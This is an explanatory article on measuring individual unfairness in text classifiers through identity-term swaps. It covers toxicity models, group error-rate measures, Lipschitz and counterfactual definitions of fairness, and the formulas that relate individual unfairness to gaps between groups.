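# Individual unfairness: measuring how a prediction changes when only the identity terms in a text change

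## Identity terms, classifiers and fairness between groups

Individual unfairness measures how much a text classifier's prediction changes when only the words that name a social group change. The usual example, from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), is a model that estimates how likely an internet comment is to be toxic. The model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, although neither sentence is insulting and they differ by only one word. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

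Identity terms are words or phrases that name or signal a social group, including pronouns and first names. A swapped pair is a text and a copy in which only the identity terms differ (researchers call the copy a counterfactual). The identity vocabulary is the list of terms that a tester looks for and exchanges. Most of the research concerns toxicity and hate speech, but the test works on any text that a model scores.

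### Scores and thresholds

A text classifier gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category it covers. A toxicity classifier learns from comments that human raters have labeled toxic or harmless, where "toxic" means rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

To act on a classifier's scores, a website has to pick a threshold and treat every score above it as positive. At 0.5, the threshold Garg and colleagues used to count errors, their model flags only one of the five sentences, the one about gay people. At 0.4 it also flags the sentence about Muslims, and at 0.25 the one about Jews, though the scores are unchanged. A test that compares scores will therefore detect the difference between "Muslim" (0.46) and "Christian" (0.04) whatever the threshold, while a test that compares decisions will detect it only if the threshold falls between those two scores.

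Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* that the choice of threshold can drastically change the result of a bias test. They add that many classifiers return only a score, and users decide how to use it. Some users never set a threshold and instead sort comments by score.

How a model is used also determines who is harmed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a hypothetical model that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, it becomes hard to discuss gay life there. If a site reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, it may publish comments containing "gay" sooner, which disadvantages everyone else. If it publishes the reviewed comments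 in one batch, commenters may notice no difference. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "fairness", which concerns the effects of using it. Under this distinction, individual unfairness falls under unintended bias, despite its name.

A toxicity score can mean less than it seems to. The best-known scores came from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), these scores do not correspond to how common or severe toxicity is, or to how many raters would agree. Jigsaw normalised them against texts that were half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real comment section, and researchers then chose thresholds study by study. A ten-point difference on one model's scale need not equal one on another's.

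### How identity terms become linked to toxicity

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, the team counted how often each of 51 identity terms occurred in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.2% and 0.1% for "Muslim". "Heterosexual" was slightly less common in toxic comments (0.02%) than overall (0.03%).

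A little arithmetic shows how strong a signal this is. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the share of toxic comments among those that contain "gay" is then about

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58,$$

against roughly 0.06 for "heterosexual". Somebody who knew nothing about a comment except that it contained the word "gay" would do better to bet on toxic. Training rewards any feature that predicts the raters' labels, and here a single word predicts them rather well.

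The neural networks could in principle have learned to use the context. But training removes a shortcut only when the shortcut causes errors, and the data had too few harmless comments with identity terms to cause many. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short, friendly sentence with an identity term resembled the typical insult in both length and vocabulary. Dixon and colleagues tested their explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages chosen to balance the terms. This narrowed the differences in error rates between terms, while adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not.

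Borkan and colleagues list several possible sources of the imbalance in the data, including the make-up of the online population, the raters' prejudices and the way comments were selected for rating. Part of the imbalance may be accurate, because people attack some groups more than others and the names of those groups appear in the attacks. The classifier errs when it applies this association between names and attacks to sentences that contain no attack.

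Those models date from 2017 and 2018, and large language models that classify comments by following a written instruction have learned from far more varied text. Still, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which developers used Perspective to filter language models' training data, so that data could be missing harmless passages that Perspective misjudged.

### Measures that compare groups

The established way to look for bias is to compare error rates between groups. In work on toxicity, a "group" nearly always means the comments that mention a particular group of people. Researchers usually don't know who wrote them.

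In this invented example, a moderation system has processed 200 comments that mention group A and 200 that mention group B, and human raters have labelled them all.

| | Mentions group A | Mentions group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 40 | 20 |
| Toxic comments that the system flags | 30 | 15 |
| Harmless comments | 160 | 180 |
| Harmless comments that the system flags | 32 | 9 |

*Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, requires the system to flag the same share of comments for each group. Here it flags 62 of 200 comments for group A (31%) and 24 of 200 for group B (12%), so the system misses parity by 19 percentage points. The calculation does not use the raters' labels.

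The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless comments that the system flags. It is 20% for group A (32 of 160) and 5% for group B (9 of 180), so a harmless comment about group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one about group B. The *false negative rate* is the share of toxic comments that the system misses. It is 25% for both groups (10 of 40 for A and 5 of 20 for B).

*Equalized odds* requires both error rates to be equal across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Write $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, $Y$ for the correct label and $A$ for the group, with 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. For two groups the condition is

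$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The line for $y=0$ requires equal false positive rates. The line for $y=1$ requires the share of toxic comments caught to be equal, and hence the share missed. The system in the table fails only the requirement for $y=0$.

Now suppose that the system's operators cut the false alarms for group A from 32 to 8. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 25%, so equalized odds holds. Statistical parity still fails, because twice as many of the comments about A are toxic, and the system flags 19% of the comments about A but 12% of those about the other group. To bring A down to 12% with the same 8 false alarms, the system could flag only 16 of the 40 toxic comments and would miss 60% of the abuse aimed at that group. Even a perfect classifier would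 violate parity here, because it would flag 20% of the comments about A and 10% of those about the other group. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, which is a good reason for research on toxicity to compare error rates, as most of it does.

With more than two groups, researchers need a way to boil the rates down to one number. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, add up each group's distance from the average over groups:

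$$\mathrm{Disp}_m = \sum_{g \in G} \left| m_g - \bar{m} \right|,$$

where $m_g$ is the accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate for group $g$ and $\bar{m}$ is the mean of those values. For the false positive rates in the table the mean is 12.5%, each group lies 7.5 points away from it, and the disparity is 15 points. Garg and colleagues instead average the absolute differences over all pairs of identity terms, which with two groups also gives 15. Add a third group with a false positive rate of 12.5% and the two recipes part ways: the sum stays at 15 while the average over pairs falls to 10. Group disparities from different papers are often not on the same scale.

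All the error-rate measures need trustworthy labels and many labelled comments about each group. Borkan and colleagues supplied much of this data with Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million rated comments, 450,000 of which are annotated with the identities they mention.

A harder problem is that people write different things about different groups. This affects even purpose-built tests such as HateCheck, a widely used set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. HateCheck has 553 sentence patterns that name a target group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, count 132 that do not appear in the same form for all seven groups, including 81 built around slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. If a classifier often misclassifies sentences with reclaimed slurs, the groups whose sentences contain them will show higher error rates, even if the classifier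 would treat a sentence the same way whichever group it named.

Another idea of fairness, individual fairness, is that similar cases should receive similar predictions. For text, a natural similar case is the same sentence with a different identity term. Individual unfairness is roughly the distance between a text's score and the average score of its copies with swapped identity terms. Computing it doesn't require anyone to label the text as toxic or not, but someone must still judge that the swap should make no difference.

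### Current uses of the test

The method developed in content moderation. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment sections of the New York Times and Vox Media. The service closes on December 31, 2026 because, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) applies swapped pairs such as "Being Asian is fun" and "Being White is fun" to moderation services sold by other companies. Researchers and platforms now also use general-purpose language models for moderation. Wang and Song tested four of these in September 2026 on the 421 HateCheck patterns that exist in identical form for all seven groups.

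Since before language models existed, economists have tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of fictitious résumés, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and counting the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to fourteen language models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to a callback without giving a score, so the effect of the name could be measured only by counting the pairs in which the decision changed.

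New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differ in the patient's gender and first name. They asked five models to rate the urgency of each case from 1 to 5. They left another 22 cases unpaired because the complaint was tied to the patient's sex, so a swap would have changed the medical facts as well as the wording. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) study systems that go further and order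 tests or prescribe drugs. They are concerned that such a system sometimes makes a different decision when nothing in the record has changed. A tester has to know how often this happens before attributing a changed decision to the patient's description.

In all these medical and hiring tests, the identity belongs to the person being assessed, and few people would defend basing a job callback on a first name. Moderation is a harder case because the identity term is part of the comment's meaning.

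The newest use is testing language models that act as judges, grading other systems' answers or picking the better of two. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) kept the two answers unchanged and added a line about each supposed author, such as that one was a man and the other a woman, then swapped the labels. They did the same with ethnicity, age and education. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a similar check in which one of the added lines attributes the answer to "an extremist". That stretches the notion of an identity term considerably, since many human readers would think an extremist's authorship relevant to how much they should trust an answer.

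## Theory: how the measure is defined

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned the idea that similar cases should receive similar predictions into a mathematical condition. They had people in mind rather than texts, and their motivating case was a credit card company that used a tracking network's profiles to choose which cards to offer first-time visitors to its website.

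The condition compares two distances. The first, $d(x,y)$, measures how far two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and equals 0 if the classifier should treat them exactly alike. The second, $D$, measures how differently the classifier treats them. Dwork and colleagues let a classifier decide partly at random, so $M(x)$ stands for the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person $x$. The condition is

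$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only two outcomes, the classifier's treatment of $x$ comes down to one number, $f(x)$, the probability of the positive outcome. For a text classifier, $f(x)$ is the score. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, add a constant $L$ that converts one scale into the other, which gives

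$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L \, d(x,y).$$

Suppose $L = 1$ and two loan applicants are 0.1 apart. If the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it has to approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

A classifier can satisfy this condition without predicting well. For example, a bank that approves each applicant with probability 0.5 satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition, and show that a computer can find it efficiently.

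Choosing $d$ is hard because somebody has to state how similar any two applicants are for the purpose of a loan. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose the distance publicly and leave it open to revision. Nine years later, Mukherjee and colleagues knew of no widely accepted distance for most tasks, and they reported that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical for that reason. The problem is worse for text, because there is no agreed measure of the distance between two arbitrary comments.

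### Swapped pairs have distance zero

A swap test needs $d$ for only one kind of pair. The tester declares that a text $x$ and its swapped copy $x'$ are at distance zero, and the condition becomes

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot 0 = 0.$$

When the tester sets the distance between the two texts to zero, their scores must be equal for any value of $L$. A true metric never assigns distance zero to two different objects, but Dwork and colleagues require only that $d$ be symmetric, never negative, and zero between an object and itself, so the tester's choice is allowed.

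Exact equality is more than any ordinary classifier achieves. Garg and colleagues allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and call a classifier fair if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every swapped copy } x'.$$

This shortcut leaves $d$ undefined for all other pairs. Suppose a classifier scores both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, but scores "My brother married a man" at 0.90 and "My brother married a woman" at 0.02. If the identity vocabulary contains "gay" and "straight" but not "man" and "woman", the classifier passes. The vocabulary determines which small part of Dwork's condition the tester checks.

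Mukherjee and colleagues try to derive a general distance from swapped pairs. Their first method represents each input as a vector and starts from groups of inputs that should be treated the same, such as sentences that differ only in a person's name. It finds the directions in which the vectors within a group differ and ignores those directions when measuring distance. Two inputs that differ only along the ignored directions are still at distance zero, but the method also defines a distance for every other pair. If the inputs in a group also differ in ways that matter, the method wrongly learns to ignore those differences too. For tasks with less agreement about which inputs are comparable, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a second method that learns from people's judgements of individual pairs.

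### Changing a word and changing a person

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define a prediction about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with all the consequences that membership would have had for the person's life. This sense of "counterfactual" is more demanding than a copy of a text with only the identity terms swapped.

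To work out those consequences they use a causal model, which is a set of equations that describe what causes what. Let $A$ be the protected attribute (race, for instance), $X$ the person's other observed features, and $U$ the background factors that neither $A$ nor $X$ causes. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction that results when the model's equation for $A$ gives way to the fixed value $a'$. Take a person with attribute $a$ and features $x$. A predictor is counterfactually fair if every outcome $y$ is as likely for this person under any alternative value $a'$ as under the actual one:

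$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a).$$

The calculation takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group like red cars too, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. In an example with invented numbers, $U$ is a driver's aggressiveness, and the true accident risk equals $U$. $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and the taste for red is $X = A + U$. One driver has $A = 1$ and $X = 3$.

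1. *Abduction:* infer the background factor from what is known. Here $U = 3 - 1 = 2$.
2. *Action:* set the attribute to its other value, $A = 0$.
3. *Prediction:* recompute everything that depends on $A$. The taste for red falls to $X = 0 + 2 = 2$.

If an insurer sets its price at $X$, this driver pays 3 in the actual world and 2 in the counterfactual one, so the price is unfair. A price of $X - A$ is fair because the driver pays 2 in both, even though the formula explicitly uses the driver's group.

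A bare swap on the same driver changes $A$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $X$ at 3. The first insurer's price stays at 3, so it passes. The second insurer's price rises from 2 to 3, so it fails. Both verdicts are the opposite of the counterfactual ones. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the same point about loans, noting that a male applicant's female counterpart would probably not have the same income, because prejudice affects which jobs women get.

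A swap test on text changes the identity term and leaves every other word the same. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this implies a simple causal model of how people write, in which identity affects only the identity term. Their example shows the limits of that model. Swapping the term in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", whereas a person writing about Jews would have written "temple".

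The causal version also requires judgement. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone applying Kusner's definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. This is much the same difficulty as choosing $d$.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, has a more basic objection. She denies that anyone can detect racial discrimination by changing a person's race and holding everything else fixed. In the television sketch her title refers to, Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man, and researchers who send out fictitious résumés use the same logic. These methods get around the practical obstacles to changing a person's race, but she objects to their assumption about what race is. She holds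 that slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories, and that these categories shape how people interpret a person's other traits. An experimenter who changes only the signs of race has reduced race to skin colour or a name. The two versions of the person are then not otherwise identical, because the same traits mean different things in each.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who changes a job applicant's listed race from Black to white but keeps the first name Jamal and the degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. Both details have a different social meaning for a white applicant than for a Black one.

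Garg and colleagues reply that they intervene on the content of a text, not on the identities of actual people. This is a sound defence of the measurement, because a classifier is a function of the text. A tester can run both versions and compare the scores without estimating what would have happened if a person's identity had been different. But the reply does not establish that a difference in scores is unfair. Identity terms affect how readers understand the words around them, as in "black power" and "white power", and such asymmetric pairs may deserve different scores.

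The reply is weaker for hiring, where the name on a résumé represents a person and the auditor wants to conclude something about discrimination against people. Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé study, in which white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, matters because readers take it as evidence of such discrimination. American law encourages this reading. In a 2020 decision that Mossé and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court described the test for discrimination "because of" sex as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

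Several scholars have tried to keep the causal reading by redefining what the experiment manipulates. Greiner and Rubin propose the employer's perception of race, Weinberger proposes the signals of race, and Sen and Wasow propose one or more components of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since criticized Greiner and Rubin's proposal, which they describe as the predominant view in causal inference.

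Mossé and colleagues instead treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level facts, just as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can change whether an object is red without changing its shade, but this is no reason to deny that redness causes the pecking. Researchers should give readers an explicit list of the lower-level facts that make up the category, so that others can dispute it.

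For text, the identity vocabulary is such a list. The framework of Mossé and colleagues also implies that it makes sense to speak of a group's effect only if nearly all the individual terms have effects close to their average. If "gay" raised a score by 0.50 and "homosexual" raised it by only 0.10, a tester could report each word's effect, but the average of 0.30 would describe neither.

### The formulas

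Let $G$ be the set of groups and let $x$ be a text that names group $g$. For each other group $h$, let $x^{(h)}$ be the copy of $x$ that names $h$ instead of $g$. There are $m = |G| - 1$ copies.

The *token fairness gap*, from Garg and colleagues, is the average size of the differences between the text and its copies:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{h \ne g} \left| f(x) - f(x^{(h)}) \right|.$$

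*Individual unfairness* (IU), as Wang and colleagues define it, is the difference between the text's score and the average score of its copies:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{h \ne g} f(x^{(h)}) \right|.$$

The gap and IU are calculated from the same quantities, but the gap takes absolute values before averaging and IU takes the absolute value afterward. For a dataset, both teams average over the texts, and Wang and colleagues report the result in percentage points.

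The teams also make their copies differently. Garg and colleagues make one copy for each alternative *term*, so a text containing one of their 35 training terms gets 34 copies. If a text contains both the original term and the alternative, they swap the two. Wang and colleagues make one copy for each alternative *group*, using two groups for race (Black and white), two for gender (female and male) and three for religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They leave out texts that name more than one of the groups, and also texts with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity.

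Wang and colleagues compute IU on the predicted class, which is the label the classifier gave the original text. If there are only two classes, "toxic" and "non-toxic", and their probabilities add up to 1, the choice of class does not affect IU, because both probabilities change by the same amount in opposite directions. With three or more classes, the choice matters. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence 0.60 for "harmless", 0.30 for "offensive" and 0.10 for "hateful", and swapping the identity terms exchanges the last two values. IU is zero because the probability of "harmless" has not changed, although the probability of "hateful" has tripled.

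In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) define a set of *perturbation scores*. Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They replaced a pronoun in each of 4,000 online comments with names from a list $N$ of controversial public figures. Here, $x_n$ is the text with name $n$, and "mean" is the average over all texts.

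- *Score sensitivity* belongs to a single name and keeps its sign: $\operatorname{mean}\,[f(x_n) - f(x)]$.
- *Score deviation* is the standard deviation of $f(x_n)$ across the names, averaged over the texts.
- *Score range* is the highest $f(x_n)$ minus the lowest, averaged over the texts.
- *Label distance* compares the set of texts flagged before the replacement with the set flagged after it. It is 1 minus the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union, averaged over the names.

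The *flip rate* is simpler than label distance. For a threshold $t$, it is the share of swapped pairs in which one version scores at least $t$ and the other scores below $t$.

Flip rate and label distance can differ greatly on the same data, because only the flip rate includes in its denominator the texts that the classifier flags in neither version. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments before a swap and 100 after it, and 80 comments are in both sets. Forty decisions have changed, so the flip rate is 4%. The union of the two sets contains 120 comments, so the label distance is $1 - 80/120 \approx 0.33$.

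Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and rewrote 22 measures in a common notation. All six measures based on swapped texts use scores, while 13 of the 16 group measures use decisions. Wang and colleagues likewise compute IU on probabilities and group disparities on accuracy and error rates. When the two kinds of measure give different results for a model, part of the difference may therefore arise because one uses scores and the other uses decisions.

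### When differences cancel

Take a sentence about one of three religions. The original scores 0.60, and the copies for the other two religions score 0.80 and 0.40. The copies average 0.60, so

$$\mathrm{IU} = |0.60 - 0.60| = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Gap} = \frac{|0.60 - 0.80| + |0.60 - 0.40|}{2} = 0.20.$$

The classifier's prediction changes with the religion, but the two differences have opposite signs and cancel. The table gives the other measures for the same sentence. The standard deviation and the range include all three versions.

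| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Individual unfairness | 0 |
| Token fairness gap | 0.20 |
| Signed difference for each copy | +0.20 and −0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the three scores | 0.16 |
| Range of the three scores | 0.40 |
| Flip rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 1 of 2 pairs |

IU never exceeds the gap, and the two are equal whenever all the copies score on the same side of the original. With only two groups there is a single copy, so both formulas reduce to $|f(x) - f(x')|$. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the cancellation can therefore affect the results for religion but not for race or gender.

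How much damage it does depends on which version of the sentence is in the dataset. If the original had been the version that scores 0.80, its copies would have scored 0.60 and 0.40, and both IU and the gap would have been 0.30. The same holds for the version that scores 0.40. A little algebra explains the pattern. If $\bar{f}$ is the average score of all versions, the original included, then

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \frac{|G|}{|G| - 1} \, \left| f(x) - \bar{f} \right|.$$

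IU is a group's distance from the overall average, multiplied by 1.5 when there are three groups. It is small for the group in the middle and large for the groups at the extremes.

If each of the three versions serves as the original once, IU averages 0.20 and the gap averages 0.27. This is the worst case for three groups, because IU averaged over the three versions is always at least three quarters of the gap averaged the same way. Wang and colleagues sample the same number of texts for each group, which keeps a middle group from dominating the average. The cancellation therefore moderately distorts the result for a whole dataset. It is more serious for anyone who uses IU to pick out individual biased predictions, as Wang and colleagues also do, because a text about the middle group can have an IU of zero even though the predictions for its copies differ by 0.40.

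### Sign, worst case and decisions

Unsigned measures record how much a classifier's scores change with the identity terms, but not which groups it scores higher. Signed measures record the direction of the change, but increases and decreases can cancel out. If a swap raises the scores of half the texts by 0.20 and lowers the rest by 0.20, the signed average is zero. In the Reddit comments that Prabhakaran and colleagues tested, some names raised the toxicity score by just over 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The score range on the same comments averaged 0.107, so a single comment's score typically varied much more than these averages suggest.

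An average can also hide one bad case among many good ones. Suppose that 33 of a text's 34 copies score the same as the original and the last scores 0.68 higher. The average gap, which Garg and colleagues report in their experiments, is only 0.02, but the classifier violates their fairness condition for any tolerance below 0.68 because the condition depends on the worst pair. However, adding terms to the list can raise a worst-case figure such as the range but never lower it, so two testers with lists of different lengths may get different ranges from the same classifier.

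The size of a score difference does not determine whether the decision flips. At a threshold of 0.5, a pair that scores 0.49 and 0.51 flips, while a pair that scores 0.60 and 0.95 does not. The first difference matters to the author whose comment is removed, while the second matters only on a site that sorts comments by score. Some flips also come from random variation in a language model's answers rather than from identity.

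The token fairness gap equals the flip rate averaged over all possible thresholds. A pair flips when the threshold falls between its two scores, so for a threshold picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the probability of a flip is $|f(x) - f(x')|$. The gap is therefore a sensible choice for a tester who doesn't know what threshold a website will use. IU has no such interpretation with three or more groups, because it can be zero even when decisions flip.

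The flip rate at any one threshold depends on how many scores lie near it. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that names moved the score less in comments that were already highly toxic (a correlation of −0.48). The label distance, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 across thresholds, still stayed high at high thresholds. This is probably because a high threshold flags few comments, so a handful of changes makes up a large share of them.

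### What makes a fairness measure individual

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) set out three requirements for any notion of individual fairness. First, it must compare cases. A university that rejects an applicant who later excels elsewhere has made a mistake, but the applicant's success alone doesn't show that the rejection was unfair. Better evidence would be that the university admitted the applicant's friend, who had lower grades.

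The second requirement is that every violation can be proved from a limited set of cases, and that no further cases can overturn the proof. Two people are enough to prove a violation of Dwork's condition. Statistical parity fails the requirement because adding or removing a single person can change whether it holds.

Third, the evidence must identify who was mistreated. Dwork's condition doesn't do this, because it forbids treating similar people differently but doesn't specify which treatment is worse.

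Swap tests meet the first requirement by construction. Garg's condition also meets the second, since one copy that differs enough from the text in score proves a violation that further copies can't overturn. IU meets the second only for a fixed list of groups. In the example with three religions, the text and the copy that scores 0.80 give an IU of 0.20, but adding the third religion lowers it to 0. The evidence therefore has to include every copy, and a tester with a longer list of groups may reach a different conclusion about the same text. Every swap test finding also relies on comparing a text with copies that nobody wrote. Ben-David and colleagues caution that counting comparisons with hypothetical individuals may be overly conservative, because it may find mistreatment where no real person received better treatment.

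IU and the gap both use an absolute value, which removes the direction that the third requirement calls for. Keeping the sign is enough in hiring, where a callback is better than no callback, but not in moderation. The author of a harmless comment wants a low toxicity score, while the target of an abusive comment wants it to get a high one. If the Muslim version of a comment scores 0.20 above the Christian version, a tester still needs to know whether the comment is abusive to tell who is worse off, and a swap test does not use that information.

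Even with a direction, a lower measured unfairness may not mean that anyone is better off. Ben-David and colleagues consider a set of similar people of whom the classifier accepts one and rejects the rest, so everyone it rejected has a valid complaint. The easiest fix is to reject the last person too, which removes all evidence of unfairness but helps nobody. A developer can lower IU in the same way, by raising the score of "Some people are straight" until it matches that of "Some people are gay".

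## Theory: what the measure implies about fairness between groups

If a classifier has a low average IU, its scores barely depend on the identity terms. But it may still score texts about one group much higher than texts about another, because people write different things about different groups. Simple arithmetic separates the effect of the identity terms from the effect of the rest of the text.

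### Splitting the gap between two groups

Take two groups, $a$ and $b$. Let $\bar f_a$ be the mean score of the real texts that name $a$, and $\bar f_b$ the mean score of the real texts that name $b$. Swap the identity terms in the $a$-texts for those of $b$, and let $\bar f_{a \to b}$ be the mean score of these copies. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar f_a - \bar f_b}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{(\bar f_a - \bar f_{a \to b})}_{\text{swap effect}} + \underbrace{(\bar f_{a \to b} - \bar f_b)}_{\text{context effect}}.$$

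This holds for any classifier, because the mean over the copies cancels out. The swap effect compares the same sentences with different identity terms, while the context effect compares different sentences that name the same group.

With two groups, the IU of a text $x$ with copy $x'$ is $|f(x) - f(x')|$. The size of an average never exceeds the average of the sizes, so for $n$ texts about $a$

$$\left| \bar f_a - \bar f_{a \to b} \right| = \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \big( f(x) - f(x') \big) \right| \le \frac{1}{n} \sum_x \left| f(x) - f(x') \right| = \text{average IU}.$$

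Average IU therefore limits the swap effect. It places no limit on the context effect, since no text about $b$ enters the calculation.

Suppose the $a$-texts average 0.30, their copies 0.28 and the $b$-texts 0.10. The gap of 0.20 between the groups consists of a swap effect of 0.02 and a context effect of 0.18. If every copy scores 0.02 below its original, average IU is only 0.02, a tenth of the gap. The context effect may or may not be a fault. People may attack group $a$ more often, in which case the higher scores are correct. Or the classifier may be reacting to harmless words that often appear with the group's name, such as "mosque", and that the identity vocabulary doesn't contain.

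Average IU can also be high when there is no gap between the groups' average scores. Suppose half of the $a$-texts score 0.20 and the other half 0.40, and the swap raises the first half by 0.20 and lowers the second half by 0.20. Originals and copies both average 0.30, so the swap effect is zero. If the $b$-texts also average 0.30, there is no gap, yet average IU is 20 points. Someone whose harmless comment scores 0.40, but would have scored 0.20 with another group's name in it, has a reasonable complaint that the group averages do not show.

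The split also depends on which group's texts the tester starts from. In the first example, suppose that putting $a$'s terms into the $b$-texts raises their mean from 0.10 to 0.25. Starting from the $b$-texts, the swap effect is then 0.15 and the context effect 0.05, although the gap is still 0.20. This can happen if an identity term changes the prediction more in a mild sentence than in a hostile one, as Prabhakaran and colleagues found for the names of public figures. A tester should therefore compute IU on both groups' texts.

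With three or more groups, the bound is weaker because IU limits only the difference between the $a$-texts and the average of all their copies. Differences from individual groups can therefore cancel out, as in the earlier example with three religions.

The same split works for decisions. If we use flags instead of scores and keep only the harmless texts, the gap is the difference in false positive rates, and the swap effect can be no larger than the flip rate. In the invented moderation system from the first section, the false positive rate was 20% for group A (32 of 160 comments) and 5% for group B, a gap of 15 points. If swapping the terms changes the decision on 8 of group A's 160 comments, the flip rate is 5%, so at most 5 of the 15 points come from the identity terms and at least 10 come from the rest of the text.

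Garg and colleagues argue that a classifier can satisfy their swap condition while completely failing equalized odds, or the reverse. In their example, two identity terms appear in entirely different contexts. A model that classified every real text correctly and every swapped copy incorrectly would satisfy equalized odds, because the copies aren't in the data. In the terms used here, a large swap effect and an equally large context effect would cancel out. Another model could give both versions of every text the same score but classify only the texts about one group correctly. Its swap effect would be zero, and the whole difference in error rates would come from context.

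### When equal treatment of pairs gives equal treatment of groups

Dwork and colleagues asked how far a classifier that treats similar people similarly can still favour one group. Their answer uses the Earthmover distance between two groups $S$ and $T$. Imagine group $S$ as a pile of earth spread over all the kinds of people in it, and rearrange the pile until it has the shape of group $T$. Moving earth costs the amount moved times the distance $d$ it travels, and the Earthmover distance $d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)$ is the lowest possible total cost. They prove that every classifier that satisfies their Lipschitz condition obeys

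$$\left| \Pr(\text{positive} \mid S) - \Pr(\text{positive} \mid T) \right| \le d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T).$$

If no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that satisfies the condition has a gap equal to the bound, so no smaller bound holds.

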